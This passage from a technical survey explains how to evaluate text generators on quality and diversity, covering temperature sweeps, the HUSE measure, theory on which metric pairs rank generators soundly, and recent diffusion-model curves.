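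A sweep can therefore rank two generators only by the metrics on its axes. The evidence against the earlier GANs is strong because they lost on several pairs of metrics with different weaknesses. For ScratchGAN, the metrics give conflicting rankings, so its rank depends on whether a user cares more about grammar and variety or about matching the overall content of real text. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues recommend using the existing metrics together because none is sufficient alone.

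### HUSE: ratings and probabilities in one classifier

Hashimoto and colleagues looked for a single measure that would respond to both faults without hiding which one was present. Their ideal measure is twice the lowest error rate that any classifier $f$ can reach on an equal mix of real and generated text:

$$L^* = 2\min_f \Pr[f(x) \text{ is wrong}] = 1 - d,$$

where $d$ is the distributional discrepancy defined earlier, so $L^*$ is 1 if the two sources are identical.

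Human readers do not know which sentences a generator leaves out, and Cai and colleagues' neural classifiers performed far worse than the ideal classifier. But the ideal classifier needs only two numbers for each text, its probability $p(x)$ in real writing and its probability $q(x)$ under the generator.

An autoregressive generator provides $q(x)$ directly. To estimate $p(x)$, Hashimoto and colleagues asked 20 online workers how typical each sentence was and averaged their ratings. On comments from Reddit, this average had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the comment actually occurred. Their measure, HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation), works as follows:

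1. Take 100 real and 100 generated sentences. For each, compute the average rating $H(x)$ and the log-probability per word, $\log q(x)/\text{length}(x)$.
2. Plot the sentences as points, with both numbers rescaled to have equal variance.
3. Classify each sentence by the labels of its 16 nearest neighbours. HUSE is twice the error rate.
4. Repeat the classification with the ratings alone to get the quality score, HUSE-Q. The diversity score is

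$$\text{HUSE-D} = 1 + \text{HUSE} - \text{HUSE-Q}.$$

In the ideal case, this distinguishes the earlier generator A, which misses half of the real sentences, from B, which writes nonsense half of the time. Both have a HUSE of 0.5. A has a quality of 1 and a diversity of 0.5, because ratings alone reveal nothing wrong with its sentences. Ratings do reveal all of B's nonsense, so its quality is 0.5 and its diversity 1.

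The experiments covered headlines for news stories, replies to Reddit comments, final sentences for short stories, and news sentences without a prompt:

| Task and setting | HUSE | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, temperature 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Headlines, temperature 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Replies, temperature 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Replies, temperature 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
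| Story endings, temperature 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| News sentences, temperature 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

(Hashimoto and colleagues print 1.02 for the last diversity score, but their formula gives 0.98.)

Lowering the temperature to 0.7 made the generated headlines easier to distinguish from real ones, because the model almost never used some of the wording that people use. For example, it gave a very low probability to the real headline "NFL's Bills shake up front office", although raters found that headline quite typical. A study that used only human ratings would have reported a large improvement at this temperature. With 200 sentences, the sampling error of HUSE is roughly 0.06, so the drop for headlines is clear, but the smaller drop for replies could be chance.

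Like a discriminator, HUSE can show that a generator is poor but cannot prove that it is good. If the ratings are a bad estimate of $p(x)$, the classifier makes more errors and the score goes up. HUSE is also too expensive to monitor a training run. Fifty test examples were often enough, but most tasks needed about 20 raters per sentence. It also requires the generator's probabilities, which are available for SeqGAN and ScratchGAN but not for many other GANs. Hashimoto and colleagues did not test any text GANs.

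### When two scores measure distance from real text

It seems obvious that a generator with both better quality and better diversity must be closer to real text. Li, Lan and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relation between Quality-Diversity Evaluation and Distribution-Fitting Goal in Text Generation*, proved that this is true only for certain pairs of metrics. They considered scores of the form

$$\text{quality} = \sum_x q(x)\,f(p(x)), \qquad \text{diversity} = \sum_x g(q(x)).$$

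A generator scores higher on quality when it produces texts that are common in real writing, because $f$ is increasing, and higher on diversity when it spreads probability more evenly, because $g$ is concave.

A reasonable pair should make a perfect copy of real text unbeatable, meaning that no other generator can improve one score without lowering the other. Li and colleagues proved that this holds for every possible distribution of real text exactly when

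$$g(u) = w\int_0^u f(t)\,dt + b\,u$$

for some constants $b$ and $w \le 0$. A weighted sum of the two scores then has its maximum at the perfect copy, and the amount by which a generator falls short of that maximum is a divergence.

One pair that meets the condition is the average log-probability of samples under the real distribution, with $f(u)=\log u$, and the entropy of the generator, with $g(u)=-u\log u$. Their sum is $-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. The generators that no other can beat on this pair are

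$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)^{\beta}}{\sum_y p(y)^{\beta}}, \qquad \beta \ge 0,$$

which is the real distribution at a temperature of $1/\beta$, applied to whole texts. A sweep of the real distribution would therefore trace the best possible curve.

BLEU paired with Self-BLEU does not meet the condition. For one-word texts and $R$ reference texts, expected BLEU corresponds to $f(u) = 1-(1-u)^R$, the chance that at least one reference contains the word. The condition holds only with one reference and two samples, whereas evaluations of text GANs use thousands of each. With so many references, a fairly common word raises BLEU almost as much as a very common one. A generator can therefore score better than real text on both metrics by avoiding rare words and using the others more evenly than people do.

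To test this on real sentences, Li and colleagues built a generator that usually copied a sentence from the reference set and otherwise printed random words. The copied sentences raised BLEU and the random words lowered Self-BLEU. When its Self-BLEU-4 matched that of real text, its BLEU-4 was 0.16 higher than real text's on image captions and 0.21 higher on news, even though it could not write sensible new sentences.

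Better scores on both BLEU and Self-BLEU are therefore weak evidence that one generator is closer to real text than another. This limitation applies to Caccia and colleagues' BLEU curves but not to their synthetic test, where one axis is the log-probability that a generator gives held-out text. No generator can have a higher expected score on that axis than the true distribution.

As a replacement, Li and colleagues propose the coverage rate and the negative repetition rate. If $P(s)$ and $Q(s)$ are the shares of a word sequence $s$ among all sequences of its length in real and generated text, then

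$$\mathrm{CR} = \sum_s Q(s)P(s), \qquad \mathrm{NRR} = -\sum_s Q(s)^2.$$

CR and NRR together give a squared distance, since $\sum_s (Q(s)-P(s))^2 = \sum_s P(s)^2 - 2\,\mathrm{CR} - \mathrm{NRR}$. On these two metrics, the generator that copied and printed random words had almost no advantage over real text. But Li and colleagues recommend sequences of only two or three words, so the metrics will miss incoherence over longer stretches, as BLEU does.

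They also varied the temperature of a maximum-likelihood model and found that the combined distance was lowest near 1. This fits the HUSE results. A lower temperature can improve individual sentences while moving the generator's output as a whole further from real text.

### Other ways to trade diversity for quality

The theory requires applying temperature to whole texts, which gives different results from applying it word by word. Suppose a generator begins a sentence with "Police" 60% of the time and "Rain" 40% of the time. It can produce ten equally likely sentences that begin with "Police" but only one that begins with "Rain", so the "Rain" sentence has a probability of 40% and each of the others 6%. A temperature of 0.5 lowers the share of "Rain" to 31% when applied word by word, but raises it to 82% when applied to whole sentences. Applying temperature to whole texts exactly would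 require the probabilities of all possible texts, which are infeasible to compute for real language.

Caccia and colleagues tried two methods that should come closer to a generator's best trade-off between quality and diversity. Rejection sampling generates sentences and discards those whose probability under the generator falls below a threshold. Stochastic beam search keeps the $k$ most probable partial sentences at each step. Both gave the maximum-likelihood model a somewhat better curve than temperature did, so a temperature sweep can understate a generator's ability. The maximum-likelihood model still beat the GAN when both models used these methods. Rejection sampling became exponentially slower as the threshold rose, and moving from $k=1$ to 2 or 3 caused large jumps along the curve, so neither method gives control that is both smooth and fast.

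Filtering with a discriminator worked less well. Caccia and colleagues trained a discriminator on samples from a finished generator and kept only the sentences it rated as likely to be real. Even with the best discriminator from 100 trials, the filtering shifted quality and diversity only slightly, so a high discriminator score was of little use for picking out better sentences in that experiment.

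A temperature sweep also requires control over the generator's next-word probabilities. Some GANs get their variety from random noise at the input, so temperature affects only part of that variety. One such model, FM-GAN, still produced varied sentences at a temperature of 0, so Caccia and colleagues also had to reduce the noise variance to cover enough of the range. The maximum-likelihood model beat FM-GAN too. Researchers cannot sweep a commercial model if its provider fixes the temperature.

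### Curves in recent work

Pynadath and colleagues revived the temperature sweep for diffusion language models under the name "generative frontiers", plotting generative perplexity against unigram entropy. They could completely change the ranking of three models, MDLM, Duo and CANDI, by adjusting each model's temperature by at most 0.1. Across different amounts of computation, Duo did best when they matched the entropy of real text, and CANDI when they matched its perplexity. The curves are more informative than any single ranking, but they share the weaknesses of their metrics, so the repeated word list Periodic-400 could still look excellent on them.

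*Spherical Brownian Diffusion for Language Modeling* (2026) also uses the sweep to follow training. It plots curves for successive checkpoints of its diffusion model and finds that later training lowers perplexity at the same entropy, especially at intermediate and high entropy. Caccia and colleagues had suggested using such curves to decide when to stop training. Unlike a discriminator, the outside model that scores the samples stays the same throughout training, so a change in the curve comes from the generator or from sampling error. The paper limits its claims about the curves to the sampler settings it tested, which is sensible because another setting changed both entropy and perplexity at every temperature.

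*UNIFUSION* traces its curves by varying the number of sampling steps, and adding steps can improve both scores. With 256 steps instead of 16, its medium-sized model had a lower perplexity (71.5 compared with 128.8) and a slightly higher entropy. The paper also points out that no competing small model beats its own on both scores. But several competitors have a lower perplexity and a lower entropy, so its model does not beat them on both scores either.

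Recent work on language models trained against discriminators still mainly evaluates each model at a single point. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* compares its students at a single temperature, 0.8. *Right in the Right Way* measures quality and diversity separately, but its main comparison reports only one value of each per method. VARL had more variety, while the generator trained only on a judge's verdicts had a slightly higher win rate, so these results don't rank one above the other.

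Both story generators are autoregressive, so a temperature sweep would be straightforward. If the generator trained on verdicts matched VARL's variety at a higher temperature and kept its lead in win rate, the discriminator would have added little on these two measures. If a higher temperature only added errors and left more than half of that generator's stories ominous, VARL would have learned something that temperature cannot provide.
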